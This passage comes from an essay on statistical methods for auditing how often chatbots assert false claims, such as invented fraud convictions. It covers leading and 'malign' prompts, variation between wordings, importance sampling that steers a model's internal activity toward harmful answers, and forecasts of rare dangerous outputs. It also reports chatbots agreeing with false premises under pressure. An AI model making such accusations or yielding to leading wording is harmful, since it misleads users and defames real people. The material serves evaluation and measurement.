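| Neutral question | 84.0% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| Tentative belief | 79.2% | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| Belief that evidence exists | 76.4% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| Request for an article | 70.3% | 61.4% | 30.0% |
| Demand for a report | 58.8% | 63.3% | 15.5% |

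Stronger wording also made the models agree more often with true claims. Gemini's accuracy on those rose from 80.3% for the neutral question to 91.4% for the demand, so the wording pushed it towards agreement whether or not the user was right. These models date from 2025, so the trend is more useful than the exact percentages. An accountant in Leicester is a harder case than the Sphinx, because the model may know nothing about him that contradicts the premise.

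NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, runs the best-known regular test of this kind. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company puts ten false news claims to each chatbot in three forms. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true, and a "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts sort the 30 answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

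Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, reports separate results for innocent, leading and malign prompts. NewsGuard tested the free version of Le Chat, a French chatbot, in April 2026 on ten false claims about the war in Iran. In English, Le Chat repeated the falsehood in response to one of the ten innocent prompts, six of the leading ones and eight of the malign ones. In French, the counts were one, seven and nine.

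Ten answers per form is a small sample. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45% for the English innocent prompts and from 26% to 88% for the leading prompts. But the same pattern appeared in both languages, and it fits the results of the much larger study by Sathyanathan and colleagues.

The headline figure of 50% is the average of the English results, with equal weight for each form of question. If 90% of users asked innocently, 9% asked leading questions and 1% had malign intentions, the same results would give an average of about 15%.

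The mix of questions also makes tests hard to compare. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period, so debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. UTS (2025) describes another test, of 13 prompts on four chatbots, in which 5% of answers repeated disinformation. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) gives the wordings for that test, some of which come from NewsGuard. The 5% and 35% rates don't contradict each other, because the tests used different claims, chatbots and sets of prompts.

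More recent results look better on the surface. The January issue of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard repeated the test in May, but its public summary of that issue gives no rate. In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 claims, presenting each as both a neutral and a leading question, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. The July test had no malign prompts, so it can't show whether chatbots had improved since January.

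### Rewording without changing the meaning

Ordinary paraphrasing has a much smaller effect on average. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-2, on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the version. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation between versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5, so most of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring. An auditor who searches answers for the word "convicted" could similarly mistake a change in phrasing for a change in the rate, because one wording of the question may produce "convicted" and another "found guilty".

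But stable averages can hide changes in the answers to individual questions. In the study by Hua and colleagues, people also checked the answers to 300 of the questions. All 12 versions led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for 73% of these questions, while the verdict depended on the version for the other 27%. An audit of one accusation is more like one of these questions than like a benchmark average.

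It is also hard to guess which wordings will lead the model to assert the falsehood. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which even strong models did substantially worse on the worst of several equivalent prompts, and it was often impossible to predict which prompt that would be. The auditor therefore has to try many wordings.

### Separating wording from chance

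Answers to two wordings can differ by chance, since answers to the same wording also vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures both kinds of variation, using 30 queries, each worded five ways, with 42 models giving 20 answers to every wording. Text similarity averaged 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of a query, so paraphrasing changed the text as a whole only slightly. An accusation can be a single sentence, though, so its presence or absence could barely change the similarity score.

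An auditor measuring an assertion rate can make the same separation by asking each wording several times. Suppose the auditor collects 50 answers to each of 20 wordings. Two wordings produce the accusation against Averdale half the time, and the other 18 never do. The chatbot makes the accusation in 50 of the 1,000 answers, a mean rate of 5%.

The variance between wordings is the average squared distance of each wording's rate from that mean:

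(2 × 0.45² + 18 × 0.05²) ÷ 20 = 0.0225

The variance within a wording is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a wording that produces the accusation half the time and zero for one that never does. Its average is

(2 × 0.25 + 18 × 0) ÷ 20 = 0.025

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between wordings:

ρ = 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.025) ≈ 0.47

If ρ were zero, every wording would have the same rate. If it were 1, each wording would produce the accusation either always or never. (In real data, chance makes the observed rates differ even when the true rates are equal, so statistical software subtracts that part before calculating ρ.)

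The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the mean. With n answers per wording, it is

1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.474 ≈ 24

Dividing 1,000 by the design effect gives about 41, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information about the mean as 41 independent ones. If the auditor ignored the clustering, the exact 95% interval would run from 3.7% to 6.5%. Wilson's interval for a 5% rate in 41 answers runs from about 1.4% to 16%.

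The wide interval applies when the 20 wordings represent all the questions people might ask. If the auditor wants the rate for only these 20 wordings, equally weighted, the choice of wordings adds no uncertainty, and the interval is about 4% to 6%. An audit report has to state which rate it gives. Most readers will assume that a published rate covers questions in general, which requires the wide interval.

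A second auditor could get a very different result. If one in ten of all possible wordings produces the accusation, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a fresh set of 20 wordings includes none of them. That auditor would report zero accusations in 1,000 answers. By the rule of three, this would seem to exclude a rate above 0.3%, although the true mean is 5%.

### More wordings or more repeats

With m wordings and n answers to each, the variance of the mean is

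between-wording variance ÷ m + within-wording variance ÷ (m × n)

Extra answers to the same wordings reduce only the second part. In the example, the first part is 0.001125 and the second is 0.000025, so extra answers would reduce the total very little. The table shows the result for other designs.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error of the mean (percentage points) |
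|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 41 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 42 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 81 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 190 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 345 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |

Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 100 wordings instead of 20 halves the standard error, while doubling the number of answers to the original 20 wordings barely reduces it. The calculation assumes that the new wordings are a fair sample of what people ask, so adding 80 paraphrases of "Who is Colin Averdale?" wouldn't help much.

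Asking each wording once gives the most precise mean but can't show which wordings tend to produce the accusation, or whether the rate differs between them. A good compromise is to ask each of 100 or 200 wordings five to ten times, then collect a new, larger sample for any that produce the accusation. Five answers give a 97% chance of catching a wording that produces it half the time, but an 86% chance of missing one that produces it 3% of the time.

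### A model for many wordings

A hierarchical model estimates the rate for each wording and the spread between wordings together. The beta-binomial is the simplest version. It treats each wording's rate pⱼ as a random draw from a beta distribution, and the number of assertions kⱼ among its nⱼ answers as a binomial count:

pⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)

kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

The mean rate is a ÷ (a + b), and the intraclass correlation is 1 ÷ (a + b + 1). A mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.47 give a ≈ 0.056 and b ≈ 1.056. With these values, most wordings have rates very close to zero and a few have high ones.

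This beta distribution is the prior for the rate of any single wording. If the auditor tries a new wording and the first answer contains the accusation, the estimated rate for that wording rises from 5% to 50%, because the wording is most likely one of the few that often produce the accusation. If every wording had the same 5% rate, the estimate would stay at 5%.

The model also lets the auditor combine wordings with different numbers of answers, and give each kind of question its own mean. Its weakness is that it assumes a shape for the distribution. In the example, it puts about 12% of wordings above a rate of 10%, which is close to the true two in 20, but it also puts about 11% between 1% and 10%, where the example has none. Twenty wordings are also too few to estimate a and b with any precision, so the auditor should publish the count for every wording alongside the model's results.

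### Choosing a summary

The same 1,000 answers can support several headline figures.

| Summary | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Unweighted mean | 5% |
| Usage-weighted mean, if the two wordings make up 1% of real questions | 0.5% |
| Share of wordings with a rate above 10% | 10% (2 of 20) |
| Rate for the worst wording | 50% |

The unweighted mean is easy to calculate but depends on which questions the auditor put on the list. Adding 20 harmless questions about tax would halve it without any change in the chatbot. The usage-weighted mean avoids this problem and is the best guide to what clients read, but an outside auditor usually has to guess the weights, so it helps to show the result under two or three plausible sets of weights. A wording with a large weight also needs more answers, because an error in its rate affects the weighted mean more.

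The share of wordings whose accusation rate exceeds a threshold shows whether the problem is widespread or confined to a few questions. This share is unreliable when many rates lie close to the threshold. For example, a wording with a true rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of producing at least five accusations in 50 answers, which would make its rate appear to be 10% or more. The hierarchical model partly corrects for this.

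Knowing which wording produces the accusation most often helps a provider fix the fault, and helps anyone assess whether a determined user could get the accusation reliably. But the highest rate is likely to rise as the auditor tries more wordings, so it means little unless the auditor also publishes how many they tried.

### Why the worst wording needs fresh answers

The highest rate observed in a sample of wordings is partly due to chance. If all 20 wordings had a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate would average about 11%, because the auditor would be selecting the count that chance had raised the most. This overestimate is much larger in an automated search. Suppose a program tries 1,000 wordings five times each, and every one has a true rate of 2%. About four of them will produce the accusation at least twice in five answers, and so appear to have a rate of 40% or more.

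The remedy is to ask the question again in the selected wording and report only the new answers. The new rate will stay near 50% if that is the wording's true rate, and fall back towards 2% if the first result was high only by chance.

The same problem arises when auditors look for an explanation. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied properties of test questions, such as length, that seem to make a model fail more often. They split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set, and compared the error rates of questions with and without each property. To estimate how large a difference chance can produce, they created meaningless "decoy" properties by randomly shuffling the labels among the discovery questions. A pattern had to stand out from the decoys in the discovery set, then appear in the holdout set in the same direction with a difference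 of at least ten percentage points.

In one analysis of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least ten points in the discovery set. Only one, at 36 points, stood out from the decoys. Its difference shrank to five points on the holdout questions, so it failed too. The true effect might not be zero, but the first estimate was very probably inflated.

An auditor could use decoys, such as shuffled labels, to study wordings. Suppose that ten of Averdale's 20 wordings mention Leicester, including both of those that produce the accusation. This is weak evidence that the name triggers the accusation, because if the auditor shuffled the "mentions Leicester" labels, both accusing wordings would get one 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). If the auditor checked five unrelated properties, each present in half the wordings, the chance that both accusing wordings shared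 at least one would be about 74%. To test whether mentioning Leicester matters, the auditor would need new wordings with and without the name.

The holdout check seems to matter more than the decoys. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from the long-document data, the decoy method still selected at least one false pattern in 23% of trials, and the holdout check reduced this to 8.5%. With a standard correction for multiple tests, the rate was 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it. The decoy method can also miss real patterns. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A pattern that fails such a test may therefore still be real, particularly in an audit with only 20 wordings.

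### Are leading questions fair?

Providers often object that testers provoke the falsehoods they report. Google told NPR that the queries were "rare" and didn't represent normal use. The objection is serious when a tester publishes one overall rate, because adding leading questions can raise that rate. For instance, the question about a fraud conviction led the model to make the accusation almost as often about the control names as about Averdale.

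In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", arguing that some people come to chatbots to confirm what they already believe and that some then cite the answers as support. There is good evidence that people ask questions with false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses a benchmark of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of the questions rest on a false presupposition. Those are mostly misunderstandings about how things work, so the figure doesn't show how many people would ask about Averdale's prison sentence. But the "scam" suggestion for the Munich publishers shows that a search box can add a suspicion to a query before the user has thought of it.

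A leading question doesn't force a chatbot to agree. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. A chatbot that tells a suspicious client how long Averdale spent in prison has made an avoidable mistake, and has made the client's suspicion look like a confirmed fact.

Leading questions are a fair test of whether a chatbot confirms a false rumour, but they don't reliably show whether it would start one. The auditor can include them without misleading readers by reporting the rate for each kind of question separately, alongside the wording used and the rate for the control names on the same question. If the provider objects that users rarely ask leading questions, it can support that with counts from its own logs.

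## Rare claims and large numbers of users

Perhaps a few hundred people a year ask a chatbot about Colin Averdale. If it accused him of fraud in one answer in 100,000, the accusation would appear once every few centuries. The same rate matters much more for someone famous. Suppose people ask the chatbot two million questions a year about Tamsin Orrell, an invented television presenter with no criminal record. At that rate, about 20 answers a year would say she had been convicted of fraud.

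If a model makes a false accusation in one of every 100,000 answers, an auditor who samples 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 answers without the accusation to rule out a rate that high, and measuring the rate to within a quarter of its value would take about six million. A model grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 3,000 harmless answers among the 300,000, and people would have to read every flagged answer to find the roughly three real accusations.

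Rare accusations can also add up across many people. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one message in a thousand asked about a named person, and one in 100,000 answers to those messages invented a crime, ChatGPT would make about 25 false accusations a day. Each might concern a different person, so an audit of any one of those people would find nothing.

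### From a rate to a number of answers

If users ask wording xⱼ a total of Nⱼ times, the expected exposure (the number of real answers that contain the target claim) is

N₁p(x₁) + N₂p(x₂) + … + Nₘp(xₘ)

The table shows one way in which the two million questions about Orrell could produce 20 accusations.

| Question | Times asked in a year | Assertion rate | Expected assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
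| "Who is Tamsin Orrell?" | 1,900,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.9 |
| "Can I trust an investment that Tamsin Orrell recommends?" | 98,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.9 |
| "Was Tamsin Orrell convicted of fraud?" | 2,000 | 0.66% | 13.2 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

The leading question makes up one question in a thousand but produces two-thirds of the accusations. An auditor who tested only the neutral question and applied its rate to all two million would expect two accusations instead of 20.

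The actual number of assertions varies around the expected number. If the answers are independent and the expected number is E, the chance of no assertions is about e⁻ᴱ, which is about two in a billion when E is 20. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. There would be one harmful answer a day on average, but 37% of days would have none.

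An outside auditor usually knows much less about the number of questions than about the rates. If users asked the leading question 200 times a year instead of 2,000, the expected total would fall to about 8. If they asked it 20,000 times, the total would rise to about 139. To choose between these figures, the auditor might have only search statistics and a guess about how many searchers now use chatbots.

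Better measurement of the rate can't make up for this. Suppose the auditor knows the total number of questions only to within a factor of 10 and the average rate to within a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in their product is a factor of

exp(√((ln 10)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 10.4

The exposure could then be anywhere from about 2 to about 200 answers. Knowing the rate exactly would reduce the uncertainty factor only from 10.4 to 10, so the auditor would do better to look for evidence about how often people ask.

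### Computing the chance of one sentence

With access to a model's token probabilities, an auditor can compute the chance of a given sentence without waiting for it to appear. Suppose an answer about Orrell begins with "She" 20% of the time. "Was" follows 10% of the time, then "convicted" 0.1%, "of" 90% and "fraud" 50%. The chance that the answer opens with "She was convicted of fraud" is the product:

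0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.000009

That is about one in 111,000. The software processes the question and the sentence together in a single pass, which takes far less computation than generating hundreds of thousands of answers. But this method needs the probabilities of words the auditor chose, and some services return probabilities only for words the model generated.

The model can make the same accusation in many other ways, so the result is a lower bound on the assertion rate, provided the answer doesn't later withdraw the accusation.

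In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show how much a test for exact wording can miss. They gave an older open model, Llama 1 13B, an excerpt from *The Great Gatsby* and computed a 14.3% chance that it would continue with exactly the words that follow in the book. Two slightly different continuations had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of an exact or nearly exact match was at least 35.8%. Checking every near match is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens.

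They search for the most probable versions. At each step, the program extends its partial continuations by one token and keeps the 20 likeliest results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the total probability. In one test, this bound reached 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

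The search works well for memorised text because the model gives it a high probability, but an accusation with a rate of one in 100,000 would probably drop out early, and the 20 surviving answers would all be harmless. An auditor could instead write several hundred accusing sentences and add up their probabilities, as long as no sentence is the beginning of another. The total would still be a lower bound, but it could show that a provider's claimed rate is too low.

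Reasoning models complicate the calculation because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it. The auditor would have to add up the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare answers common and then corrects for having done so. The auditor alters the model so that it makes the accusation more often, and collects n answers from the altered version. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimated assertion rate is

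(1/n) × Σ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), summed over the answers that assert the claim

Each answer is weighted by p/q, so one that the alteration made a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average because each answer appears with probability q and has weight p/q, and these multiply to p.

Suppose the original model states Orrell's conviction plainly in 8 answers in a million and hedges it in another 2. The altered model states it plainly in 20% of its answers and hedges it in 1%. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all answers of the same kind have the same weight.

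| Kind of answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 altered answers | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 0.0008% | 20% | 0.00004 | 200 | 0.008 |
| Hedged assertion | 0.0002% | 1% | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. A thousand answers from the original model would almost certainly have contained no accusation.

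The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces some forms of the accusation. Suppose it hedges the accusation only once in 10,000 answers. About 90% of samples of 1,000 would then contain no hedged accusation, and the estimate would be about 20% too low. In most of the other samples, a single hedged answer with a weight of 0.02 would push the estimate to almost three times the true rate. A sample without hedged answers looks consistent, so the auditor can't easily tell that its estimate is too low.

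Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on five open models. They compared each model's internal activity on safe and unsafe text, and added the difference to its calculations to make harmful answers more likely. On 313 harmful requests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked at least as well as plain sampling for measuring how often two of the models hallucinated in reply to leading questions.

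The study checked its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm the lowest ones, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. A single answer per request can be an unreliable test of whether a model will ever answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

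Rewording a request also changed the rates. Phi-4's estimated rate for a request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewrites with nearly the same meaning. Rewording had little effect on average benchmark scores in the study by Hua and colleagues, but rare behaviour seems to be much more sensitive to it. An auditor could put a lot of work into measuring the rate for one wording precisely and still learn little about the rate for another.

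An auditor can also favour rare answers without altering the model's calculations. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut a finished text at some point and had the model rewrite the rest. They accepted or rejected each new version using a rule that made rare texts more likely, then weighted the results to correct for this selection. They used this method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

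### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If every answer that reaches step 4 must also have reached steps 1, 2 and 3, then

P(step 4) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × P(step 4 | step 3)

For Orrell, the steps might be these:

| Step | Chance, once the answer has reached the step before |
|---|---|
| The answer mentions a crime | 1 in 50 |
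| It links the crime to Orrell | 1 in 20 |
| The crime is fraud | 1 in 10 |
| She has a conviction for it | 1 in 10 |

The product is one in 100,000. To estimate it, the auditor starts 1,000 answers and stops each one as soon as it mentions a crime, which about 20 will do. The auditor makes 50 copies of each of these partial answers and has the model continue all 1,000 copies, of which about 50 will link the crime to Orrell. The auditor repeats this procedure for the last two steps. In total, the auditor generates about 4,000 partial answers to estimate a rate of one assertion per 100,000 complete answers.

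If the answers at each step were independent, the standard error would be about 29% of the rate, a precision that would otherwise take over a million complete answers. In practice the standard error is larger because the thousand copies all descend from about 20 openings. If most accusations follow an unusual opening that isn't among those 20, the estimate will be too low.

Liu and colleagues tested a related method in which each partial answer carries a weight. At regular points, the program groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. It copies answers in sparse groups, drops some from crowded groups, and divides each group's total weight among its remaining answers. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour. Early in an answer, the grouping relies on the model's internal activity, because the first few words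 may give little sign of how the answer will end.

In one test, a small story-writing model continued a harmless opening with toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Estimates from one version of the method averaged 1.25 per 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07, so any single run could have been far off. The method was about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many samples. The figure of 1.24 is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories in just over a million.

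### The first studies of very low probabilities

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this kind of problem for language models as "low probability estimation". Wu and Hilton studied how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The temperature was zero, so only the input was random. An audit of one fixed question instead keeps the input constant and samples random answers.

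The researchers used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find each token's true probability, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then estimated those probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

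Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that would produce the token. The other approach extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Its best version split each record of that activity into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

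That ranking depends on how the study scored errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities. An auditor couldn't do that in a real audit, because the true probability is what they are trying to find.

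*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models, inputs and range of probabilities, with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. It also introduced a form of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal activity instead of its text. When the penalty treated both errors about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

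The best method therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer a method that errs on the high side, while someone about to accuse the developer in public should worry more about overestimates. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹ the "true" value is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs.

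The methods in both studies predict single tokens in small models and need access to the models' internal calculations. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter them out. An accusation against Orrell can take many forms and run to a paragraph, so these results don't show that either method would work on a commercial chatbot.

### Forecasting from the highest rates in a small test

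A developer who has tested only 1,000 questions may also want to predict how often the worst of 100,000 would produce the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, 2025) estimates the rate of the behaviour for each test question and studies how the highest rates grow as the number of questions increases.

Let Q(n) be the rate that one question in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they assume that

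−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᶜ

where C and c are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, and they fit the line to the ten highest rates in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Many different distributions have similar tails, so the highest few values can sometimes predict still higher ones.

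In a hypothetical test of 1,000 wordings about Orrell, one wording in a hundred has a rate of at least one in a million, and one in a thousand has a rate of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of wordings.

| Wordings (n) | −ln Q(n) | Rate that one wording in n reaches | Source |
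|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

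They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n questions gets one answer, which is closer to exposure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 1,000 test questions, the average error here was a factor of about 20. That is a large error for an estimate of how many people read an accusation, but a developer may still be able to use the estimate to decide which problem to examine first.

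Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so they missed answers that gave the same instructions with different wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a key term. They were right 75% of the time when predicting whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions people will ask later. They also assume that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail, and that the same shape continues beyond the test's range. The study extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. An outsider's list of wordings for Orrell is not a random sample of her fans' questions, so the first assumption would probably fail. If the auditor estimated each rate from a hundred answers, the ten highest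 estimates would also be partly due to luck, which would distort the line.

### What an outsider can learn from text alone

An outside auditor usually can't alter a commercial model, read its internal activity or restart it from the middle of an answer. The most useful thing they can do is sample many wordings and look for any with higher rates. In the first table, the leading question has a rate of 0.66%, which the auditor could measure to within a quarter of its value by collecting about 9,000 answers. For the neutral question, they could collect 30,000 answers and, if none contained the accusation, conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000. They could then report that they expect about 13 accusations from the leading question and at most 190 from the neutral one, if their figures for how often people ask are right.

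Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting using only text in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with lists of random numbers and convert each list into a string of tokens, which becomes the prompt. They score the answers, keep the prompts with the highest scores, make small random changes to the numbers behind them, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth for four rounds and half of the last group passes the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or one in 20,000. They estimated how often prompts lead to extremely long answers for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries.

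This method would be hard to use for Orrell. Length rises gradually, so the program can detect which prompts are getting closer, whereas nearly every answer about Orrell would be equally harmless. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer, which many commercial services don't guarantee. Most importantly, nobody types the prompts it generates. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

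### What logs and donated conversations would add

Providers can test models on questions that people have asked. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts how often unwanted behaviour appears. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after GPT-5.4's release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But a sample of past conversations, like any other sample, can miss rare events.

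OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see this evidence, because users' conversations are private. It has also tested WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. Such a collection may contain no questions about Orrell, but it could still show how often people ask leading questions about celebrities, which would be a better basis for the weights than a guess.

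The provider's logs would help measure exposure because they record how many times people asked each question and what answers they received. A random sample of 10,000 of the two million answers would be of little use, since it would contain 0.1 accusations on average. The provider would have to search all two million for Orrell's name together with words such as "fraud", "guilty" and "prison", and have people read the matches.

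The search terms must be broad, because a random check of the answers that didn't match can't show that the search caught everything. If people read 10,000 of those answers and found no accusation, there could still be about 600 among the two million. An independent examiner could watch the search and publish only the counts, to protect users' privacy. Asking the chatbot how many people saw the claim can't replace the search, even if it gives a figure as exact as the 2,843,917 users in one lawsuit, because it can invent a number just as it can invent a conviction.

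Donated conversations could reduce the uncertainty about how often people ask. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users, and a random sample of 5,000 donate a year of their conversations. These conversations would contain about 100 questions about Orrell. If each came from a different person, the auditor could estimate the yearly total as roughly 1.6 to 2.4 million, a much narrower range than the earlier factor of ten. In practice, donors are volunteers rather than a random sample, so the auditor should recruit them without mentioning Orrell and compare their age and chatbot use with those of other users.

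The donations would almost certainly contain no accusation, since at a rate of one in 100,000 the expected number of accusations in 100 answers is 0.001. They would probably also miss the leading question, which makes up only one question in a thousand but produces most of the accusations. The auditor would need about a hundred times as many donors, or a count from the provider, to learn how often people ask it.

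## Whether the claim persists after updates and corrections

Suppose Colin Averdale complains, and a month later the provider says it has fixed the problem. He asks the chatbot who he is and gets an answer about tax advice. But most people who asked before the complaint also got that answer, because the accusation appeared in only 3% of answers. To find out whether the accusation has gone, an auditor has to measure the rate again and compare it with the earlier one.

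### Conversations, days, versions and corrections

A false claim persists if its assertion rate stays above a stated level. Auditors can check for persistence over several periods.

Within a single conversation, a chatbot that has accused Averdale may well repeat the accusation in later answers. The auditor can save a conversation that contains the accusation, send 200 copies of it through the developer interface, and end each with "That's wrong, he has no convictions. Who is he?" If 20 of the replies repeat the accusation, the rate after a user's correction is 10%. A correction like this doesn't change the model, so it normally affects only the conversation where it is made. Even if the chatbot apologises to Averdale, it can still accuse him when a client asks about him in another conversation.

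The rate can also change from one day to the next while the model's name stays the same, as some verdicts did in Suzuki's tests on medical documents. It can change much more when the provider releases a new version. The provider may also change something in response to the complaint, but the effect of such a correction is hard to distinguish from that of a new version, since the two often arrive at about the same time.

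### How long a measured rate stays current

An assertion rate describes the model the auditor questioned, and the provider decides how long that model stays available. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, followed several models for 13 months. In September 2025, Facchini had four of them act as venture capital investors and decide, from a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026 with the models then available, and made 248,400 requests in all.

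| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 |
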